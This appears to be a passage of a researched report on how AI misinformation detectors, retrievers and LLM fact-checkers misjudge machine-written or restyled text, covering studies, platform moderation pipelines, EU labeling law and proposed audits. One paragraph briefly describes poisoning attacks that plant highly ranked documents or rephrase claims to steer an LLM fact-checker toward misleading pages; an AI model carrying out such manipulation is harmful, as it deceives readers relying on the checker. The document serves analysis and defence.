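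The study was mainly about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Singh and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 54 right, then gives 40 with 70% confidence and gets 20 right. The first group contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.4 × 0.2, so the error is 0.08.

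The table shows accuracy in percent and the calibration error. The restyled figures are averages over the four versions, except in the column for the most damaging version.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, restyled | Accuracy, worst version | Calibration error, original → restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, PolitiFact | 74 | 45 | 33 | 0.12 → 0.39 |
| LLaMA, GossipCop | 60 | 37 | 33 | 0.17 → 0.45 |
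| LLaMA, Labeled Unreliable News | 87 | 49 | 37 | 0.02 → 0.34 |
| Qwen, PolitiFact | 77 | 43 | 32 | 0.18 → 0.54 |
| Qwen, GossipCop | 62 | 36 | 31 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| Qwen, Labeled Unreliable News | 89 | 53 | 41 | 0.07 → 0.40 |
| Mistral, PolitiFact | 74 | 52 | 37 | 0.08 → 0.33 |
| Mistral, GossipCop | 59 | 40 | 36 | 0.18 → 0.40 |
| Mistral, Labeled Unreliable News | 77 | 51 | 40 | 0.05 → 0.30 |

The worst version pushed every model's accuracy significantly below the 50% expected from guessing, but confidence hardly fell. On Labeled Unreliable News, LLaMA's accuracy fell by 38 points, while the calibration errors suggest that its average confidence fell only from about 87% to about 82%. An operator who sent only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would therefore miss many of these mistakes.

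Singh and colleagues used the logit lens to see where in the models the overconfidence arose. A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally gives an answer only after the last one. The logit lens applies the final output step to each earlier layer, which shows what the model would have answered at that point. On original articles, the 32-layer models settled on an answer at around layer 22. Their confidence then rose above their accuracy, and the last few layers brought it back down. On restyled articles, confidence stayed high through those last layers even though accuracy was at or below chance.

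As with RoBERTa on the same articles, much of LLaMA's loss of accuracy seems to come from labeling true articles in tabloid style as false. Its accuracy on Labeled Unreliable News was about 37% when the true articles were in the style of the National Enquirer and about 59% when they were in the style of The Sun. The false articles were the same in both cases.

A separate comparison supports the same conclusion. Objective and neutral rewrites increased the calibration error by at most 0.10, while sensational and emotional ones increased it by 0.22 to 0.40. Singh and colleagues did not report accepted false claims separately from rejected true ones, so their results do not rule out that neutral rewriting lets more false claims through.

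GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and its sensational articles may be unusually uniform. Singh and colleagues also note that the models might do worse on any task with such odd text. They suggest testing this by having the models identify the topic of the same rewrites, but have not yet done so.

### Newer models without sources

The three models in that study are small and were already old by 2026. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* is the most relevant test of newer ones. In it, Huiqian Lai gave accurate GossipCop articles to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 20.9% of 1,421 celebrity stories and 12.1% of 379 hard-news stories. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude and Gemini rarely flagged either kind, though Lai does not report how many false articles they caught.

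Lai then had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the celebrity stories as hard news. If the tabloid tone had caused the false alarms, the rewrites should have produced fewer of them. DeepSeek flagged five stories as false both before and after the rewrite, while GPT-5.2 flagged 11 before and 16 after. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict from false to true on two stories and from true to false on seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rewrites were also about 40% shorter and kept only about half of the original names, so the missing detail may have led GPT-5.2 to flag more stories.

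DeepSeek's verdicts were also unstable. When Lai reran the same prompt on the 249 celebrity stories that DeepSeek had flagged, 94 verdicts changed, although the model was set to minimize randomness. Telling DeepSeek to act as an entertainment-news fact-checker corrected about half of the remaining false alarms, but in a small trial the same instruction corrected only 3 of 33 false alarms from GPT-5.2.

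Lai's restyling test did not include false articles. The best recent evidence on those comes from *Many Ways to Be Fake*, in which Wang and colleagues tested zero-shot judges on machine-written false news. The table gives the percentage of false articles that each of three judges caught in the version of the benchmark where a model had revised every article at least once.

| Judge | Built around a false statement | True facts slightly altered | Imitation of a real news article |
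|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2 | 1.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.6 | 51.7 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 66.0 | 74.9 |

The newer models did far better than GPT-4o, which labeled nearly all the subtler articles true. But the benchmark has no accurate articles, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better judgment and how much from a greater tendency to label articles false. Gemini still missed a third of the articles with small factual changes. Revisions that adjusted the style or added true facts made articles harder to catch than revisions that added invented experts or extra background, because the invented material gave the judge more errors to find.

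None of these studies tests a 2026 frontier model on true and false versions of the same claims, each written in several styles. The newer models appear to depend less on tone than LLaMA-3-8B does, but the evidence is 50 rewritten stories, all of them true.

### What claim extraction removes

A claim checker first reduces an article to short factual statements. It should extract roughly the same statement, "The Harlow Bay council voted to close the municipal pool permanently," from both the human-written false post, with its capitals and exclamation marks, and the machine-written false report in the tone of a news agency. It then retrieves the council's minutes and finds that the closure is for eight months. That comparison doesn't depend on the tone of the original or on who wrote it.

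*FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) describes a tool that works this way. It gives a separate verdict on each claim for each piece of evidence, explains the verdict, and labels the type of source, so a reader can see whether the verdict rests on council minutes or an anonymous blog.

Extraction can also introduce errors. If an article says that someone "allegedly" took a bribe and the extractor drops that word, the checker will test a stronger claim than the article made. If an article mixes nine true statements with one false one, the checker can catch the false one only if the extractor includes it.

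Errors also accumulate across claims. Suppose a checker correctly accepts 95% of true claims and its mistakes are independent. An accurate article with ten claims then has about a 60% chance of passing (0.95¹⁰). A system that rejects an article after one failed claim would reject about 40% of such articles, even though its accuracy on single claims looks good.

### Claims that give away their own label

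A model that checks extracted claims can still judge them by their wording instead of the evidence. The clearest example comes from FEVER, a large collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. A model has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims without any evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% from always giving the same answer.

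The people who wrote FEVER's false claims often added a negation to a true one. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" were in refuted claims. A model could learn to rely on those phrases and ignore the evidence.

Schuster and colleagues then built a test that a model cannot solve by reading only the claim. They started with a pair, such as the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a Wikipedia sentence that says the same. They wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence call Roth American. Swapping the evidence between the pairs gives two more pairs, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Each claim appears once with the label "supports" and once with "refutes", so its wording cannot predict the label.

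These are the accuracies of three models that had trained on FEVER and received both the claim and the evidence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Original FEVER pairs | Newly written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN, a leading FEVER system | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| ESIM, an older neural network | 80.8 | 55.9 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 |

The models had the evidence they needed but made little use of it. Some of the drop may instead come from the many new pairs that contradict the real world. BERT's earlier training included Wikipedia, so it might have learned there that Roth is English and relied on that over the evidence. Schuster and colleagues doubt that world knowledge explains much of the claim-only result, because a simpler model scored 57.3% on claims alone with word vectors that carry such knowledge and 54.1% with random ones.

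Another fix gave more weight to training claims that contained a giveaway phrase but had a different label from the one the phrase usually signaled. This raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs to 61.6% and lowered it on ordinary FEVER to 84.6%. The best later result reported in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) was 66.25%, still far below the accuracy on the original pairs.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 79.1% on FEVER from the claim alone and 92.2% with the evidence, excluding the "insufficient" class. A high FEVER score is therefore weak evidence that a model compares claims with sources.

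No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the swapped-evidence test with current language models. A model that checks claims without training on FEVER has less opportunity to learn the dataset's phrases, so this bias probably matters less today. But current models store much more factual knowledge than BERT did, and they could still rely on it when the evidence they are given contradicts it.

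### Search engines that favor machine-written pages

Before a model can weigh evidence, a search program has to find it. Many such programs are neural retrievers, which turn the claim and every available passage into vectors and return the passages whose vectors best match the claim's. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested them on two collections, including SciFact, which contains research abstracts for checking scientific claims. They added a language model's rewrite of each passage to the collections and found that neural retrievers tended to rank the rewrites above the originals. The preference was even stronger in programs that reorder the initial results.

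Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the effect and traced it to training. Contriever, a retriever, initially ranked a relevant human-written abstract first for 27.7% of the SciFact claims and a relevant machine-written one first for 22.7%. After further training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search queries with passages labeled as relevant, it ranked a relevant human-written abstract first for 24.0% of the claims and a relevant machine-written one first for 31.0%.

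Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. Their measure gives more weight to higher places in the top five results. Some of their results for fact-checking collections are shown below, converted into the percentage of those places held by machine-written text. An unbiased retriever would score about 50.

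| Retriever | Type | FEVER | Climate-FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | Trained on relevance labels | 60 | 66 | 51 |
| TAS-B | Trained on relevance labels | 51 | 54 | 53 |
| DRAGON | Trained on relevance labels | 52 | 55 | 52 |
| BGE | General-purpose | 48 | 52 | 49 |
| E5 | General-purpose | 48 | 39 | 50 |
| BCE | General-purpose | 35 | 18 | 49 |

The five retrievers in the study that were trained mainly on relevance labels all favored machine text on all 14 collections, though the preference was usually small on these three. General-purpose retrievers had no consistent preference, and BCE strongly favored human text. Keyword search also varies in which kind of text it ranks higher, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). The bias that Dai and colleagues found therefore still exists in 2026, but only in some retrievers.

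Huang and colleagues attribute the bias to a shortcut learned in training. In MS MARCO, relevant passages tend to have more predictable wording than the others. Machine-written text also tends to be more predictable, so a retriever that learns to rank predictable wording higher will favor it. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) also attributes the bias to predictability. But in Huang and colleagues' data, the correlation between predictability and ranking scores was only 0.02 to 0.03. When Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own networks, it agreed with relevance about as often as chance. The effect of the training data is well supported, but predictability probably explains only a small part of it.

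These experiments measured how pages were ranked, but not the verdicts that followed. Preferring machine-written pages costs a fact-checker little when they accurately restate human ones, but it does harm when a false machine-written page displaces an accurate one.

### Language models that prefer machine-written text

A language model may also favor machine text when it reads the results. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, models chose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a language model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recalculated the choice rates from the original data and found that each of the five models chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

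The models showed no clear extra preference for their own writing. Żatuchin compared how often each model chose its own text with how often it chose other models' text, adjusting for each writer's appeal and each judge's tendency to choose machine text. The difference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Using one model to write and another to judge would therefore not remove the bias toward machine text.

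Those judges included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old by now, but studies with other models found similar preferences:

- Models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent human ones, and larger models did so more strongly, according to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025).
- *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models preferred machine-written summaries to human ones, including summaries by other models.
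- In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models chose text with headings, bullet points and similar formatting 17 to 40 points more often than human readers did. That comparison used only 30 pairs of texts.

Explicit authorship labels can have the opposite effect. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, when researchers told three models who had written their source documents, the models could favor those labeled as human-written.

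Tests in 2025 and 2026 still found a preference for machine text, but they had models choose the better text, not the true one. A model could rate a fluent page highly and still correctly judge that it doesn't support a claim. The preference is most likely to matter when two sources conflict and there is no other basis for choosing between them. A detector that treats machine writing as a sign of falsehood would flag a machine-written article, whereas a checker with this preference could accept a false article because machine-written pages supported it.

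### Agents that search for themselves

An agent can open the council's minutes, notice that they are from the wrong month and search again. It therefore depends less on its first search results, but it also has more decisions to make. It might check a claim more thoroughly if the article sounds alarming, or stop early if it sounds calm. It might also copy a misleading phrase from the article into its search and find only pages that repeat it. These effects are plausible, but the available results do not measure them.

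The measured results are for overall accuracy. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (October 2026) reports that earlier language-model agents were 54.2% to 72.8% accurate when they had to find their own evidence, and more than 81.6% accurate when people had selected it. The figures come from several papers, so some of the gap may reflect different tests, but finding the right evidence seems to be a major weakness. The paper's own system, SkillCheck, gives agents access to guidance from professional fact-checking organizations. It improved accuracy and cut running costs by about 61%.

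Even when a strong model has the right records, it can misread them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could tell which numbers in papers by AI research agents were traceable to the experimental records. The model accepted 102 numbers as traceable, and human reviewers agreed on 91 of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the reviewers was 0.64, while the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.96. When a simple rule-based program also had to accept each number, 51 of 52 acceptances were right, but the two together found only about half of the traceable numbers. The paper recommends using the language model to sort cases for human review rather than to give final verdicts.

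This task has little to do with the style of news, and the accuracy figures for agents don't separate errors caused by style from errors caused by poor searches. A direct test would give an agent the same claim in several articles, written by people and by models in different tones, while keeping the available sources fixed. If the verdict changed between articles more often than it does when the agent checks the same article twice, style would be the likely cause.

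### Claims that evidence cannot settle

If a report about a council vote is online before the minutes are, an agent checking it can find only other news reports, some of which may have copied the first. The correct verdict can also change with time, so a checker needs the date of a claim as well as its text. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019.

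Some claims have no public source, such as a celebrity's account of a private conversation. Lai examined 85 false alarms from DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 and found that in 35 of them the model had treated a claim about someone's private life as inherently unverifiable. Doubting such a claim was reasonable, but the doubt did not justify labeling the story fake. *Beyond fabrication* states the principle as "Non-verification is not evidence of falsehood." A checker that must answer true or false cannot follow this principle, so it needs a third option for insufficient evidence.

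In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) propose checking claims against what a model learned in training, because retrieval is error-prone and depends on which documents are available. This could help with an old claim whose source has disappeared, but not with a claim about an event after the model's training.

Checking claims is hardest when sources exist but are false. Wei and colleagues describe attacks in which someone plants documents in the collection that a checker searches, writes them so that they rank highly, or rephrases a claim to steer the search towards misleading pages. An agent that accepts one such page can carry the error into its later searches. Language models make these pages easy to produce, and a retriever that favors machine text would rank them higher.

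The number of pages supporting a claim can also mislead a checker. Suppose a supporting page is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, one page raises the probability that the claim is true to 75%. Five independent pages raise the odds to 3⁵, or 243 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. But if a language model wrote all five from the same false report, they provide no more evidence than one page, and the probability should stay at 75%. To tell the two cases apart, a checker has to trace the source of each page's information, and rewriting removes the shared wording that would have revealed a common source.

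## What the errors mean for platforms that use AI in fact-checking

The large platforms mostly leave the final verdict on a post to people. Software selects which posts people check, sometimes limits a post's reach until they have checked it, and increasingly drafts the correction. The harm from a mistake depends on which of these jobs the software is doing. Wrongly flagging an article for review wastes a fact-checker's time. If the platform also hides the article until the review is done, the writer loses readers.

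### Where software comes in

Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) describes a classifier that estimated how likely a fact-checker was to rate a post false. It combined signals such as the record of the page sharing the post, comments from readers who didn't believe it, and reports from users. These signals come from people's behavior, so the classifier did not rely only on the post's text, although wording may also have played a part.

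Meta, which owns Facebook, still uses such predictions outside the United States, and a post can lose reach before any fact-checker has seen it. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, states that the company may temporarily show predicted misinformation lower in the feed. The ranking rules in Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* contain the same provision. In the United States, Meta no longer works with fact-checkers and relies instead on Community Notes. Users write these corrections, which appear only if people who normally disagree with each other find them helpful, as Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* explains.

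Once a fact-checker has rated a post false, Meta also labels identical and nearly identical copies. It generally doesn't label posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change in phrasing can turn a false claim into a true one. This caution is reasonable, but it helps anyone who uses a language model to reword a debunked story, since each paraphrase may need a new check.

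TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation* describes a similar process for videos. TikTok finds possible misinformation through automated tools, user reports and tips from experts. Moderators check each claim against a database of earlier fact-checks and send new claims to partner organizations. TikTok may keep a video out of the For You feed of recommended videos while the claim is being checked, and also if the checkers can't settle it. In the United States, vetted users can also suggest written context for videos, according to Axios' *TikTok releases Footnotes and other safety tools* (2025).

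X has given language models a larger role since September 2025, when it began letting developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes. X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes shown as helpful on the platform in June 2026 (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Renée DiResta, who runs an AI note writer, reports that X operates the six dominant ones (DiResta, 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*).

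Before the Community Writer drafts anything, a classifier called the Notable Post Model selects posts by predicting whether each will receive a note that raters find helpful. Its inputs are engagement figures, the author's history, details such as the post's age and language, and a vector of the post's text. In the largest of X's four feeds of candidate posts, it passed 17.1% of about 683,000 posts over four weeks. It also discarded about a quarter of the posts in that feed on which people had successfully placed their own notes. For the remaining posts, language models search the web and write drafts, other models screen the drafts, and human raters, who can see that a program wrote the notes, decide which ones appear.

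The British charity Full Fact uses AI to find claims worth checking, but its AI team never asks a model whether a claim is true (*How AI can help fact checkers*, 2025). The software scores each claim by how much it deserves a check, and fact-checkers do the research and write the articles. On a typical weekday the tools process about a third of a million sentences, and a fine-tuned BERT model removes types of claim that nobody can verify, such as predictions (Full Fact). A false claim that scores low may never reach a fact-checker. One tool for health videos can search for emotive language, among other things, so a falsehood in a calm tone could be easier to overlook.

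### What the platforms have not disclosed

None of these documents gives a system's accuracy separately for human-written and machine-written posts. Meta's and TikTok's descriptions also leave out how much weight their systems give to wording, how much machine text the training data contains, and how often fact-checkers clear a post that has already lost reach. X is much more open. Miller and colleagues released the Community Writer's code, including the code for training the Notable Post Model, but they break down their results by topic, feed and type of note writer, not by whether a person or a machine wrote the posts.

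No platform appears to have published a test of whether the detector it uses treats machine writing as a sign of falsehood. The bias could be weaker on platforms than in the laboratory, because a system that also uses an account's history and readers' reactions can rely less on wording. But readers' reactions can also reintroduce the bias. If readers distrust a post because it sounds like a chatbot and say so in the comments, a classifier that counts expressions of disbelief will score the post as more likely to be false.

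### An example with 10,000 articles

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 articles, of which 5% are false. A language model wrote 40% of the true articles and 40% of the false ones, so knowing who wrote an article doesn't help predict whether it is true. The platform uses one of two versions of RoBERTa-large, which were trained differently, and each is as accurate as Su, Cardie and Nakov found it to be on GossipCop++. The lopsided version was trained on false articles that were half machine-written and true articles that were all human-written. The table shows how many articles each version would flag as false.

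| Class | Articles | Flagged after lopsided training | Flagged after human-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written true | 5,700 | 1,103 | 929 |
| Machine-written true | 3,800 | 3,061 | 763 |
| Human-written false | 300 | 226 | 234 |
| Machine-written false | 200 | 200 | 171 |

After lopsided training, the detector flags about 4,160 true articles and 426 false ones, so only 9% of its flags are correct. That share rises to 19% after human-only training, when it flags about 1,690 true articles and 404 false ones. Lopsided training catches about 20 more false articles but also raises almost 2,500 more false alarms.

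Even the better version is wrong four times out of five, mainly because false articles are rare. If π is the share of articles that are false, r the share of false articles that the detector flags and f the share of true articles that it flags, the proportion of flags that are right is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

The human-only version flags 81% of false articles (r = 0.81) and 18% of true ones (f = 0.18). On a test set that is half false, 82% of the articles it flags would be false. If only 5% of articles were false (π = 0.05), that figure would drop to 19%, and f would have to fall to about 0.04 for half of the flagged articles to be false. A benchmark with equal numbers of true and false articles therefore makes a detector look far more useful than it would be on a platform where most articles are true.

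Training on equal numbers from all four classes doesn't solve the problem here. A detector trained this way would flag about 500 accurate machine-written articles, fewer than either of the other versions, but it would also flag about 1,900 accurate human-written ones. About 16% of its flags would be right.

The number of false alarms can also change while the detector stays the same. If a language model had written only 10% of the articles, the lopsided version would have flagged about 2,420 true articles instead of 4,160, and the human-only version about 1,690 instead of 1,580. An operator who measured the lopsided version only when few people used language models would badly underestimate the harm it does today.

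If fact-checkers reviewed 200 flagged articles a day, chosen at random, they would find about 19 false ones a day with the lopsided version and 39 with the human-only one. Reviewing every flagged article would take 23 days with the first and 10 with the second. Checking the highest scores first would normally find more false articles, but a detector that gives machine-written text its highest scores could fill the top of the queue with accurate machine-written articles. If the platform limits the reach of flagged articles until they are reviewed, the limit could last until readers have lost interest in the news.

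The reviews may then distort the next version of the detector. Of the false articles that the lopsided version catches, 47% are machine-written. If the platform adds these false articles to its training data and takes its true examples from older, human-written reports in established newspapers, it will repeat the original bias. If it also adds the articles that reviewers cleared, 74% of those true examples will be machine-written. That mix could cause the opposite error and let machine-written falsehoods pass.

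These laboratory rates may not hold on a real platform. They come from celebrity news, and the same human-only detector flagged more than two-thirds of accurate human-written articles about politics. The 5% and the 40% are assumptions. The example shows how the errors combine, but a platform would have to use its own rates to work out how many articles it wrongly flags.

### People who write with a model's help

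The lopsided detector flags 81% of accurate machine-written articles and 19% of accurate human-written ones, so most of the harm falls on people who used a language model honestly. They include a reporter who had a draft tidied up and, in an example from *CrisisFake*, a disaster victim who had a message translated. These writers can do little to avoid being flagged, because disclosing the help doesn't change a score based on wording, and writing without it may mean publishing in poor English or not at all.

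People who write without any help may have the same trouble if their English resembles a model's. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven authorship detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors classified 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they misclassified few essays by American eighth-graders. Most of the detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's words are, and writers with smaller vocabularies tend to choose more predictable words. False alarms fell sharply after ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays.

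That sample was small, and the detectors date from 2023, so current ones may do better. The detectors tested also did not judge truth. A misinformation detector that has learned to recognize authorship could have the same weakness. This risk is plausible but has not been demonstrated, because the experiments on GossipCop++ did not compare native with non-native writers.

A biased detector could also suppress corrections. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes an experiment with 4,293 registered US voters before the 2024 election. Some read a short machine-written article that warned them about a false election rumor, while others read a neutral article. All of them then read a persuasive article that promoted the rumor. Average belief in the rumor rose 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among those who had read the neutral article and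 fell slightly among those who had read the warning. A text-only detector could wrongly flag such warnings because a model wrote them and because they have to repeat the rumor to refute it.

### People harmed by the falsehoods that pass

A false article that a detector misses can harm its readers and anyone it lies about. In the example, nearly all of the 74 false articles that the lopsided version misses are human-written. A detector trained on the opposite mix, where all the machine-written articles are true, would miss about 60 human-written falsehoods and 159 of the 200 machine-written ones. A propagandist using a language model would benefit most from this second detector.

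Other safeguards may not catch what the detector misses. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that crowdsourced notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (October 2026). The other three-quarters or more is something else, so a platform that concentrated on machine-made content would neglect most of the problem. The figure doesn't show how likely machine-made content is to be false, because that also depends on how much accurate content is machine-made, which fact-checkers have little reason to count.

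Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, examined 112 pieces of machine-made or machine-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026. It classed 94 as substantively false or misleading and 18 as only narrowly inaccurate. It judged that 46 could cause or contribute to specific harms, such as violence, financial loss or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. The collection is not a random sample, and it consists of videos, audio, images and chatbots' false statements, so it provides little evidence about news articles. A text-only detector could not have examined much of it.

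### Labels that state the origin of a post

A platform can tell readers where a post came from without judging whether it is true. X is testing automatic tags for posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Meta's fact-checking rules already treat origin and accuracy separately for images, audio and video. Under Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, synthetic media gets a rating for alteration if it could mislead people into believing something with no basis in fact. Media with one of Meta's AI labels is exempt from this rating, and media whose only fault is a false claim is rated "false" instead.

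Readers do not fully separate whether a model wrote a text from whether the text is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*, ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling headlines as "AI-generated" made people rate them as less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false". It arose because readers assumed that a model had written the whole article without supervision.

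Labeling an accurate report as AI-generated therefore mildly discourages readers from trusting it. If a detector assigned the labels, it would also label work by people whose prose merely resembles a model's. More specific wording, such as "translated with AI", might reduce the damage by correcting the assumption that no person was involved. But usually only the writer knows what the model did, and a dishonest writer can choose the most flattering description.

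### What EU law requires

The European Union has required labels on some machine-written text since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). The rule is part of the AI Act and covers AI-generated or AI-manipulated text published on matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The Commission's code of practice is voluntary.

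Publishers can be exempt from labeling AI text in four ways, according to Montti (2026) in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*. The Act itself requires no label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper can publish a machine-drafted report without a label once an editor has checked it. This is sensible because the editor answers for the facts, but it means a missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

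Companies that supply AI systems have a separate duty to mark the output so that software can recognize it. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm CMS. The rules don't cover standard editing, AI News reports. Although these marks provide no evidence about whether a text is true, they could give platforms better evidence of its origin than a guess from style, at least until someone rewrites it with a tool that leaves no mark.

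A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers moderation. If a platform removes or demotes a post for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms, it must give the user who posted it a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automated means. The user can complain, and the platform may not settle the complaint by automated means alone. Platforms must also report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, with exceptions for small companies.

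These duties would help a writer whom a detector had wrongly flagged, but they leave two gaps. A platform can satisfy the reporting rule with an overall error rate, even if the rate for accurate machine-written articles is 81%. It is also debatable whether a platform must explain why it lowered a post in the feed when the post was only predicted to be false and nobody has yet decided that it breaks a rule. Meta describes how it notifies people whose posts fact-checkers have rated, but mentions no notice for posts only predicted to be false.

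### Ways to reduce the harm

A platform could use a text-only score to choose posts for review, but never to limit their reach. False alarms would then take up fact-checkers' time but would not harm writers. The strongest argument against this is that review adds delay. Even in X's largest and fastest feed, half of the candidate posts were already more than three hours old, and a false story can do much of its damage in that time. Platforms could still act quickly on other grounds, for example when an account with a record of hoaxes posts something that spreads unusually fast. If they use the text score to limit reach, the limit should expire after a few hours unless a person renews it.

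Some researchers would keep authorship as a minor input. Srba and colleagues list machine-generated text among the "credibility signals" that an algorithm can combine into a score, along with signals such as bias and persuasion techniques. But the right weight is hard to choose. It is zero in the example of the 10,000 articles, and elsewhere it depends on the mix of articles, which will change as more people use language models. A text-only detector may also have learned to use authorship already, in which case a separate authorship signal counts it twice. Signs of machine writing seem more useful for other tasks, such as finding networks of accounts that post many versions of one story. The evidence against those accounts is that they coordinate, which an honest writer using a translation tool doesn't do.

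Whatever a platform decides, it needs to know its error rate for each of the four classes. Platforms don't know who wrote most posts, and an authorship detector would add its own errors to the audit. An auditor could avoid this problem by using matched pairs. The auditor would take 700 posts that people wrote and fact-checkers confirmed, have a language model polish or translate each one, and check that the facts survived. The platform's system would then score both versions with the same account history, comments and other signals. If the system flagged more of the rewritten posts, their wording would be the cause. With 700 posts and a false-alarm rate near 20%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a bias similar in size to the one found in the laboratory. Repeating the test with confirmed falsehoods would show whether the system misses more of them after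 rewriting.

Such an audit costs little compared with running a moderation system. Platforms may object that publishing the results would teach propagandists which rewrites evade detection. That is a fair reason to show the results for false posts only to vetted auditors, but not to withhold the rate at which the system flags accurate posts. The audit would also need repeating as language models change, since a detector can react differently to each one.

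Human review is the most common safeguard, and it catches errors. Columbia Journalism Review found numerous AI-written Community Notes that were wrong or lacked important context, including one by a program that apparently lacked the information that Donald Trump was serving a second term. In the cases it describes, human raters kept the notes from appearing. Letting a chatbot decide instead would be risky. When Full Fact (2026) asked about false claims then in circulation, several models gave misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published its own fact-check.

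But reviewers' time is limited, and agreement can be hard to reach. Of the notes on X that are undecided because they have too few ratings or too little agreement, 54% have fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for a note to appear. DiResta describes a rumor that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials disputed it, and both people and AI programs wrote notes, but none of the notes got through the rating process. DiResta also found that many official websites block automated visitors, so her program often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an election office has already published.

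An appeal can correct a mistake that review missed. TikTok notifies people when it acts on their posts under its misinformation policies and lets them appeal. But appeals put the work on the person who was wronged, and a writer who needed a model's help with English may also struggle to argue a case in English. By the time an appeal succeeds, the news may be old. Successful appeals are useful evidence of bias if the platform asks whether the writer used a language model, but they can't replace an audit, because many people never appeal and nobody appeals when a detector passes a falsehood.

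A useful appeal also depends on the explanation given with the decision. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study of 291 Americans in which some posts came with a reference to contradicting evidence, some with a warning about suspicious wording, and some with no explanation. Participants preferred an explanation to none, and they tended to trust AI more than people to spot "red flags" in a post. That trust is misplaced if the red flag is a style that honest writers now share. A writer who is told that the council's minutes give a different date can check the minutes and correct the article or contest the decision, but one who is told only that the phrasing looked unusual has nothing to check.
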